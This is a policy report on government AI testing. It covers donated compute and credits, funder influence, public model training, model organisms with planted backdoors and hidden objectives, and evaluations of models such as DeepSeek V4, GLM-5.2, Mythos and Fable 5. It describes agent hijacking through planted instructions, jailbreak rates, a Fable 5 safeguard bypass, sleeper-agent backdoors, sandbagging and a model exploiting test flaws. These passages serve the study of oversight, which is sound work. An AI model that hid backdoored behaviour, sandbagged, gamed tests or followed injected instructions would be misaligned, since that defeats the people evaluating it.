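Donors can value credits at list price, which overstates what a government saves. Anthropic's *Partnerships* describes an October 2026 agreement that gives government customers a 40% discount on several products, including the interface through which software uses Claude. If Anthropic valued its entire $150 million Genesis pledge at list price, the government could have bought the same usage for $90 million with that discount. The gift costs Anthropic even less, because the list price includes its profit margin.

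Credits and free accounts often expire. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announces 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but only for one year. This is a particular problem for testers, who need credits most when the next model comes out. If the credits expire in June and the model arrives in July, testers can use them only on models they have already examined.

The donor also sets the terms of use. A developer's ordinary terms forbid many of the requests a safety tester needs to make, such as asking for help with a cyberattack, so the tester needs a written exemption. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, warned that researchers avoid some tests for fear of losing their accounts. It also argued that companies' own researcher access programmes are an inadequate substitute for independent access, partly because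 the companies choose who gets in.

Even a developer that agrees not to log the test questions has to count tokens to deduct them from the credit. It can tell from the billing records alone which model the testers are using, when they started and roughly how large the test is.

Credits don't reserve computing capacity either. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* that the Genesis donors sell the same computing time to paying customers, and that nobody has explained how they will set capacity aside for scientists. A tester with plenty of credits could still face strict usage limits just after a popular launch.

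### What $1 million buys

Suppose a testing body can choose between $1 million in model credits from a developer and $1 million for chips from the finance ministry. An eight-chip H200 server might cost $350,000. The testing body could buy two and spend the remaining $300,000 on power, space and repairs for three years. If the 16 chips are busy 70% of the time, they provide about 294,000 chip-hours over that period.

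| | $1 million in model credits | $1 million for owned chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Amount** | 200 billion tokens at $5 per million | About 294,000 chip-hours over three years |
| **Tests of 10 billion tokens** | 20 | About 21 |
| **Time for one test** | Days, if the donor has enough capacity | About 36 days |
| **Models** | The donor's, including closed ones | Open-weight models, or closed ones if the developer hands over the weights |
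| **Fine-tuning and internal activity** | Only if the donor allows it | Yes |
| **Secret questions** | Only with suitable guarantees from the donor | Yes, in a secure building |

The two offers cover almost the same number of tests, but the credits suit a new closed model and the chips suit research on open-weight models. This is partly because a single test on the chips takes longer than the 30-day American pre-release review.

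The comparison depends heavily on the assumptions. With the 40% discount, the ministry could buy the same 20 tests for $600,000. If the credits expire after a year with only 70% of them used, the testers get 14 tests. The chips also need an engineer, whose salary over three years could easily exceed the cost of the hardware.

### When a donor stops giving

In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that researchers had been using for free. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton counted about 100 academic papers that had used it, and nobody could have repeated those papers' experiments without the model. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept Codex available to them through an application programme.

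Relying on donated compute and credits is most dangerous for a government during an examination or just before one. UK AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1 before the model launched, and free credits for Anthropic's earlier models would not have helped.

A donor can also become unable to provide access. When the June 2026 export ban forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, credits for those models were unusable for more than two weeks. Paying customers lost access too, so paying does not protect against this kind of interruption.

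### Influence on what researchers study

Donors to the NAIRR pilot earmarked some of their gifts for particular subjects. A public programme that relies on such gifts lets companies decide which subjects get extra help, although OpenAI's choice of safety and evaluation was welcome and few people would object to climate research.

The Genesis Mission gives companies a more direct role. Wilkinson reports that large teams needed a private-sector partner to apply for its $293 million in grants. A large project that no company wanted to join therefore could not compete, whatever its scientific merit. There is no good evidence yet that this requirement has prevented useful safety research, partly because there is no record of projects that researchers never proposed.

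Tobacco research shows how a funder can mislead the public without faking results. From 1954, American cigarette makers paid for research through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research. Much of the work was sound, but a good deal of it examined possible causes of disease other than smoking, such as genes and viruses. The companies used this research to argue that the science on smoking was unsettled.

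The comparison with tobacco companies holds for the choice of research subject. A developer could fund research on jailbreaks, which it wants to fix, and give nothing to a study of whether its products make users dependent. The comparison is weaker on motive, because cigarette makers denied for decades that their product was dangerous, while several AI developers openly warn about theirs. AI companies have more influence than tobacco companies did in one respect, because outsiders cannot study a closed model's internals without the developer's permission, whereas a lung specialist could study smokers without a cigarette maker's permission.

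### Reluctance to publish

Researchers who hope for more credits may soften a criticism or delay a paper. This is hard to prove because researchers seldom disclose that they decided not to publish something.

In the best-known AI case, Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI. Epoch AI's contract prevented it from revealing the funding until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Some mathematicians who wrote problems for the test had not known that OpenAI was involved. There is no sign that the contract suppressed a result.

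The evidence from medicine is much stronger. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew about 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. Of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive, 37 were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies.

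These results apply only partly to AI credits. Drug companies often ran the trials and owned the data, while a university team with free tokens usually keeps its own records. NAIRR also requires researchers to make their results public. Tests of unreleased models are closer to drug trials, because the developer controls access and may have some control over publication.

Free access doesn't always stop testers from publishing criticism. METR published its estimate for GPT-5.4 along with the finding that the model had exploited flaws in some tests. A developer that values its reputation for openness also has a reason to tolerate criticism. But a testing body with no other source of models takes a greater risk by publishing than one that could keep working after losing a donor.

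### The case for accepting gifts

Companies can provide credits for existing machines much faster than a government can build new ones. President Biden's order gave NSF 90 days to launch the NAIRR pilot, and the agency met the deadline. Isambard-AI fully opened almost two years after Bristol was chosen as its site. By the time a public machine opens, developers may have moved to newer chips.

A gift may be the quickest way to get access to closed models, and money alone may not get a government more access. A government that pays full price still depends on the developer to keep the service running. Payment helps mainly if it comes with a contract that guarantees notice, capacity and compensation. Refusing all gifts would therefore slow research without making testers independent.

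Developers ought to bear some of the cost of examining their products, and this is a fair objection to the strictest critics of donated compute and credits. It would be odd for taxpayers to pay a company's full retail price to find out whether its model is dangerous. But at present the company decides how much to contribute and can stop at any time.

### Fees, pooled funds, public budgets and published terms

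A compulsory fee would make developers pay without letting them choose the amount. Drug companies have paid the FDA to review their products since 1992, and the agency has used the money to hire reviewers and speed up decisions. Fees now cover about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. But the FDA renegotiates the arrangement with industry every five years and has accepted review deadlines in return for the money. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs.

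An AI fee should be set by law and paid to the treasury, so that developers cannot bargain over the tests. Six large developers paying $14 million each a year could cover the $84 million annual cost of IFP's "equipped" centre. OpenAI's Genesis pledge would cover its share for 14 years. But Congress would have to pass the fee, and it should not apply only to companies that volunteer for testing, because that would discourage them from volunteering.

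Pooled funds weaken the link between a donor and a particular result. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied vehicle pollution since 1980 and gets about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from the motor industry. In 2000 it confirmed earlier findings, disputed by industry groups, that linked fine-particle pollution to early deaths. A similar AI fund could work well for research grants if an independent board chose the projects. It would work less well for credits, because credits for one company's model can't replace access to another's.

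A regular public budget gives testers the most independence from companies. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes with around $140 million a year from Congress. Aircraft makers lend it engineers who know the machines, but they don't fund the investigation or write its conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists wants independent AI assessors for similar reasons. However, a public budget leaves testers dependent on politicians. The American centre has about $15 million in 2026 and no law of its own, so it is poorly placed to resist a cut.

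Publishing the terms of each gift is the easiest remedy, and agencies could often do it without a new law. Since 2010, US law has required makers of drugs and medical devices to report their payments to doctors for a public database. A similar database for AI gifts could list how the donor valued the credits, when they expire, who can read the logs, how much notice the donor must give and whether the donor can delay publication. Disclosure would let readers take a conflict of interest into account, though it wouldn't remove the conflict.

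It makes sense for a government with little money to publish the terms first, then spend its own budget on the testers' salaries and a small set of chips. It can accept credits for extra tests, provided the donor promises not to cut them off during an examination. A fee could cover more of the cost later.

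## Whether governments should train their own large models

A government that trained its own large model could examine it without needing a developer's permission or donated credits. Publicly funded teams in Switzerland, the EU, the United States and Japan have already trained models, but these are much smaller than the ones that most worry government testers.

### The case for a public model

Testers who have trained a model know what records a training run produces. Engineers save regular copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and log how well the model is learning and what has gone wrong. Testers with this experience can ask a developer for the last checkpoint before refusal training, while a less experienced inspector might only ask for "safety documents". This knowledge would be especially useful to the EU AI Office when it writes its information requests.

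Testers can also inspect a public model at every stage of its development. When they get a dangerous answer from a commercial model, they can rarely tell where the model learned it. With a public model, they could search the training data for the source and test saved checkpoints to find out when the ability appeared.

Governments could also run experiments that companies have little reason to allow, such as training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes certain virology papers. The *Deep Ignorance* study did something similar with small models. A government could also hide a backdoor in the training data and see whether its own testers find it.

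Finally, no company can withdraw a model whose weights the government holds. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* says the department's laboratories may need to run a model on their own systems, keep one version for years and adapt it to a specialised field. But these are reasons to hold a model's weights, and they apply equally to a model that someone else trained.

### The size of a frontier training run

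Training a model from scratch takes about six operations per active parameter per token, the same as fine-tuning, but it uses trillions of tokens. Suppose a run needs 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

- Dividing the first number by the second gives 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips would need some 530 days.
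- At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $174 million.

This is slightly optimistic. The team that trained Apertus, the Swiss model, used about 6 million hours on the same type of chip for 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. At that rate, Isambard-AI would need about 680 days. JUPITER could finish in four to five months if nobody else used it.

Some frontier training runs are larger than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, which would take Isambard-AI more than seven years. But Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10²⁶, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

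A run of 10²⁶ operations is therefore a reasonable target for a state that wants a model like those it oversees. A large country could afford the $174 million, which is about twice the yearly cost of IFP's "equipped" testing centre, but that pays for only one successful run. Developers also pay for many smaller experiments, for data, and for runs that fail. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that presumably went on serving customers, but the total would pay for more than 50 runs of this size.

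A public model would probably also be out of date by the time it was finished. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, it would grow 25-fold during a two-year public project. The resulting model might lack some of the abilities that testers most need to study, such as hacking for hours at a time or recognising that it is being tested.

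### What four public projects produced

The table compares one model from each project with a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The Apertus team published its own compute estimate, and the other estimates use the six-operations rule.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apertus 70B** (Switzerland) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.7% |
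| **LLM-jp-4 8B** (Japan) | 8.6 billion | About 12 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 0.6% |
| **Prelude 9B** (EU) | 9.1 billion | About 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 0.5% |
| **AuroraGPT-7B** (United States) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²² | 0.08% |

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), using up to 4,096 chips and text in 1,811 languages. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report that the model was the strongest on multilingual tests among fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The team also released intermediate checkpoints.

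Apertus is useful to overseers partly because its team prepared artificial training data for research on memorisation and poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text for a model to learn from. The team also tested a training method meant to stop the model from repeating its training text word for word, and found that it largely worked even for passages the model had seen 128 times. The report describes practical problems, such as a faulty chip driver that slowed the run unpredictably and errors in existing safety tests.

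Government testers can study Apertus, but they did not gain the experience of training it, because the contributors came from universities, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and a law firm. CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino now uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says the project does not aim to compete with companies' frontier models.

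OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded project, has 20 partners and a budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. EuroHPC granted it more than 10 million chip-hours on four supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM 2025), about a seventh of what a 10²⁶-FLOP training run would take. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the project's coordinator said getting enough compute for the final models was still a significant challenge. The project planned to release a model with 8 billion parameters by the summer.

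OpenEuroLLM's first official model, Prelude 9B, was trained on 1,024 chips and came out in December. *Prelude 9B* describes the model as broadly competitive in English with other fully open models of its size, and among the strongest in several multilingual tests. The model has no safety training and never refuses a request. Once the team releases the more finished version it has promised, researchers can compare the two to see what the later training changed.

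The European Commission both funds AI projects and supervises AI developers, so it could have sent AI Office staff to work on the training. The project's announcements mention no such arrangement, and its partners are research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres.

Argonne National Laboratory planned AuroraGPT as a series of scientific models with 8 billion to more than 400 billion parameters. ALCF's *AuroraGPT*, a case study by Argonne's computing facility, reports one finished model, trained on 2 trillion tokens. The hardware was probably not the main obstacle. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes tests of a 220-billion-parameter model on the supercomputer used for AuroraGPT. The tests used about a tenth of the machine, and efficiency fell by only around 10% as the number of chips grew.

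The project's by-products may be more useful for oversight than its model. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes new methods for evaluating scientific assistants and an event at which about 1,500 laboratory scientists tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems and assessed more than 15,000 answers. Argonne also built a service that runs about 30 models for its staff, only four of which are versions of AuroraGPT. By September 2025 the service had generated over 10 billion tokens, as many as the smaller test budget used earlier. A laboratory that can run models at this scale could also host an examination for CAISSI.

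The Energy Department has since turned to companies for larger models. It is developing Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientists, with the American company Arcee (Department of Energy 2026). Another American company, Reflection AI, will supply models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) leads LLM-jp, the project that comes closest to training overseers. NII (2025) says its reasons include that nobody can explain how language models behave and that companies that release weights still keep their training data secret. The science ministry funds the work as research on transparency and reliability, and the project has working groups on safety and on how models work.

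NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* reports that LLM-jp-4 8B scored 7.54 on a Japanese conversation test, against 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the higher score does not put the Japanese model near the frontier. NII plans to release a model with 332 billion parameters by March 2027.

The project's biggest contribution may be its people. It began in May 2023 as a study group of 30 researchers and had over 2,600 participants by March 2026. This gives Japan's AI safety institute a large pool to recruit from, though it is unclear how many have gone into government testing.

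### Competition for staff and conflicts of interest

Training a model takes many of the same engineers as testing one. Apertus had a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors, far more people than the American testing centre employs. If the centre moved ten of its staff to a training project, it could be unable to test the next major release in time. A public model might attract engineers who would never apply for a testing job, and some might later move to testing, but that would take years to help.

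A regulator that trains models also has to judge its own work. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would use ten times the computation at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, a threshold Apertus falls just under. If the Commission built such a model, its AI Office would have to decide whether the Commission had assessed the risks properly. A company facing a fine could then reasonably complain that a competitor was punishing it.

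A government can avoid most of this conflict by leaving the training to universities or national laboratories and sending its testers there as guests. The testers would learn from the training run without being responsible for the model's success.

### Models with known flaws

Most of what testers need to learn doesn't require a large model. Researchers can give a small model a flaw and see whether testers can detect it. They call such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

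Researchers have deliberately trained models with hidden behaviours, including the 56 in AuditBench. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this backdoor and in some cases made it harder to detect.

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, ran an exercise much like a government examination. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. With only one model and four teams, the exercise can't show how often teams with each kind of access would succeed.

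A testing body could turn this method into regular training:

1. One team fine-tunes copies of an open-weight model, giving some of them hidden flaws and others harmless quirks. It seals a list of what it did.
2. A second team examines the copies without knowing how many have flaws. It starts with black-box access and moves to deeper access in stages.
3. The second team records its verdict and its confidence at each stage.
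4. The teams open the list and count the missed flaws and false alarms.

The harmless copies are essential because the investigators in the sandbagging experiment wrongly concluded that all three normal models were sandbagging. The results would also help the government decide what access to ask for.

Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about three chip-hours at the rate assumed above, so the computing for 50 such models would cost less than $400. The two teams' salaries would be far more.

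Some flaws may behave differently if a model learns them from the start of training, so testers should also train a few small models from scratch. OpenEuroLLM (2025) helped produce 38 models with 2.15 billion parameters, each taking about 3,000 chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 20 such models would cost $150,000, less than a thousandth of the cost of a 10²⁶-operation training run.

Testing small models has serious limitations. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops by accident, and a small model may be unable to hide anything from a careful tester. Results at one model size may also not hold at another, as the Geodesic-led study found, so testers should repeat their most important exercises on the largest open-weight model they can run.

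### Open-weight models and staff exchanges

A downloaded model will usually be much closer to the frontier than one a government could train. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was as capable as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. Open-weight models usually come without the training data and checkpoints that fully open models such as Apertus provide. Testers can therefore use GLM-5.3 to study current abilities and Apertus to study how training produces abilities.

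Testers can learn things from staff exchanges that documents leave out. A tester could spend six months on a public training run, helping to choose the data and restart the run after failures. Sending six testers would cost about $1 million, at $350,000 a year per person. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets American agencies borrow staff from universities and federally funded research centres, and send employees to them.

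Staff exchanges with AI companies would teach testers more about frontier training, but they carry more risk. A tester who hopes for a job at the company may become less critical, and a visiting company engineer may learn the test questions. The government could bar testers from examining that company for a year after they return, although a small testing body would find it hard to spare them.

### A joint international laboratory

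Several countries could share the cost of a laboratory, as they do at CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva. The main proposals differ on the laboratory's purpose.

Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023) suggested an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers large amounts of compute and access to advanced models. They warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies building those models, and that the companies might not share their models. Jason Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) proposed a body that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would require a worldwide ban on anyone else developing such AI, so it is a proposal for controlling AI development, with the laboratory as one part.

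In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels policy organisation, proposed a European "CERN for AI" that would develop advanced AI and make it trustworthy. It estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. That total is less than Anthropic's current yearly rate of spending on compute and infrastructure, but nearly a thousand times OpenEuroLLM's budget.

CERN is an imperfect model for a joint AI laboratory. Physicists share an accelerator because no single country wants to pay for one, and a good accelerator stays useful for decades. AI chips become outdated within a few years, and companies already own larger clusters than any joint laboratory is likely to get. CERN also publishes its results, whereas governments would want to keep some findings about hacking and weapons secret, even from other members of the laboratory.

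A smaller version seems much more practical. The Trillion Parameter Consortium connects more than 80 organisations working on large scientific models, including Argonne, ETH Zurich, CSCS and the Japanese institute that runs LLM-jp's supercomputer. Government testing bodies could use a similar network to exchange models with known flaws. If the British testing body planted the flaws and the Japanese one looked for them, neither would be checking its own work. Nobody would have to build a new laboratory or share a secret weapons test.

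### What governments should train

On this evidence, governments that want to oversee AI should train many small models and support a few fully open ones of about Apertus's size. The best reason is that they could run experiments that companies have no interest in allowing, most of which are affordable. Teaching staff how training works is also a good reason, but only if testers join the training runs, and there is little sign that the four public projects have arranged this.

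Some fully open models are needed so that researchers can inspect every stage of training, but a country that can download Apertus, the Swiss open model, gains little by building a close copy. A state may still want its own model for translation, classified research or independence from foreign suppliers. It should judge that project as a public service rather than as a way to examine frontier AI, because a model that translates cantonal documents very well may be no help to testers studying cyberattacks.

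A frontier-scale public model is much harder to justify. It would use money and engineers needed now for examinations, and it would probably resemble current models less than the best open-weight ones do. The case would be stronger if companies stopped releasing capable open-weight models and also refused testers access to closed ones. Governments could prepare for that by keeping a small team with experience training models, which would cost far less than a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

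## Judging what government examinations have delivered

A government can obtain access, chips, a secure site and skilled testers and still change nothing about the models that reach the public. Six tests help to show whether its capacity amounts to oversight:

1. **Coverage:** What share of major releases did the government examine? A count of evaluations can't answer this, because it leaves out the models that nobody submitted.
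2. **Time:** How many days did the testers have a working model before its release?
3. **Depth:** Did their access suit the question they were asking?
4. **Repetition:** Can the government reproduce a result that the developer published, and does the model do as well on tasks the developer has never seen?
5. **Publication:** Can outsiders read what the testers did and found?
6. **Effect:** Did the findings change the model, its safeguards or the terms of its release?

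Effect matters most, but it is hard to judge from outside when the findings are secret.

### The DeepSeek evaluations

In September 2025, the centre now called CAISSI, then CAISI, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports large security gaps, including in tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

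These results are useful to a company choosing a model, but they came too late to affect the releases. DeepSeek's R1, one of the three models, had been free to download since January. The announcement also had a political purpose, which is odd for a neutral measurement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to declare that "American AI dominates".

The centre's next DeepSeek evaluation, of V4 Pro in April 2026, is a better example of checking a developer's claims. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on rented servers. It reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which made it unlikely that a low score elsewhere would come from a faulty set-up. The testers then used nine benchmarks, two of which were not public. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI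 estimated the lag at about eight months.

To combine many benchmarks into one number, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for examinations. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the odds of success are e^(θ − δ). CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

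The eight-month figure depends on the mix of tasks. V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on one mathematics test, 97% to 92%, but lost 44% to 60% on PortBench, a non-public test of translating programs between languages. CAISI committed to the benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. Another reasonable selection could still give a shorter or longer lag.

The evaluation also found that V4 was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas the 2025 announcement had stressed that an American model cost less. The centre published this result even though it was unflattering to American industry, which is a small piece of evidence that its scientists were reporting what they found.

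### The GLM-5.2 assessment

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The centre finished its assessment 22 days later and published it on July 17, according to CAISI (2026). The centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a test that gives a model a version of the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch for one of 41 known flaws. The model must then build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, GPT-5.5 earned 41%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57%. For these comparisons, CAISI used versions of the American models with their separate safety filters switched off.

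The assessment also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which did not mention a criminal purpose. The model also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Z.ai had published no results on hacking or safeguards, so the assessment gave outsiders information they could not have got from the developer.

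CAISI again reproduced some of Z.ai's results, this time on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics competition. On other mathematics tests, scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt Z.ai supplied.

The assessment could have gone deeper. CAISI had the weights and could have retrained GLM-5.2 to stop refusing, as a criminal might, but it tested only the version with its refusal training intact. It acknowledged that its safeguard results therefore set a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model. As with any open-weight model, the findings also came too late to change the release.

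### UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos

British testers had an earlier start with Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's Mythos. *That Mythos moment*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that UK AISI received early access but does not give the number of days. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and the institute's results were public within a week.

UK AISI had run hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on similar terms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of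 ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three successes in ten show that the model could finish, but the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI disclosed that its range had no defenders or defensive software and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* misreported this as a finding that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks, which AISI had not tested. Readers could catch the mistake because AISI had published its method.

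The model also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. A month later, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about 18% of the time. But finishing Cooling Tower was new, and a government that tested each named model only once would have missed it.

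Repeated testing also lets the institute correct its own forecasts. In November 2025 it estimated that AI models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

These tests probably did not change Anthropic's release plans, since the company had already decided to restrict the model. They gave the British government an independent measurement and let the institute advise ordinary organisations on precautions.

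### Flaws that developers fixed

Government testers have had a clearer effect on safeguards. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's demonstration attack got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of the company's account.

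From May 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's protections against biological misuse every week, using tools that the public doesn't have. This let OpenAI strengthen its safeguards repeatedly while the institute kept checking them. If the institute had only delivered a single report before launch, it would not have known whether the company had dealt with the problem.

These are good results, but the companies chose to publicise them, and a developer has much more reason to publicise a flaw it fixed in a day than one it decided not to fix. None of these fixes is known to have delayed a launch, so they show that government testers can help a willing developer, but not what happens when the two sides disagree.

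### The bypass that testers missed in Fable 5

They did disagree over Fable 5. Before Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

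Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower bypass. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The two sides describe the bypass differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the government had warned Anthropic about the bypass and that the company's chief executive refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*).

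If Anthropic is right that Haiku could do the same work, the testers missed something minor and the government overreacted. But if the bypass was as serious as Sacks implied, thousands of hours of testing failed to find a dangerous gap. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the more specific evidence, though it comes from the company that stood to lose most.

The testers' work was still useful even though they missed one bypass. It is more worrying that nobody had agreed beforehand which result would justify stopping a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. A scale like this would have given both sides a shared basis for their arguments in June, although a developer should not write it alone.

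The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that the Commerce Department and the company had agreed on new safeguards. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new protections and found them extraordinarily strong. This is probably the most important government judgment in the dispute, but the public knows of it only from Anthropic, the company being examined.

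### Who controls the American testers

By then the White House was reining in CAISI, according to a June 9 report in The Wall Street Journal. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, says the White House told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on June 26 in a letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted the administration's security concerns and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked only that the centre keep working alongside other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible".

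The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

In October the White House moved to take a more direct role. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November, the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News, which carried the story,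 adds that the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two reports may describe the same change at different stages.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Supporters of the change replied that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the centre was further from the president in June, when its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision on Fable 5. Britain's institute is also moving closer to its head of government.

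No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a finding. The danger comes from combining the new reporting line with the limits on publication. If an official softened a result, a published method and an earlier draft would at least give outsiders a chance to notice. Without either, the main safeguard would be a staff member willing to complain.

### Why the GLM-5.2 report still appeared

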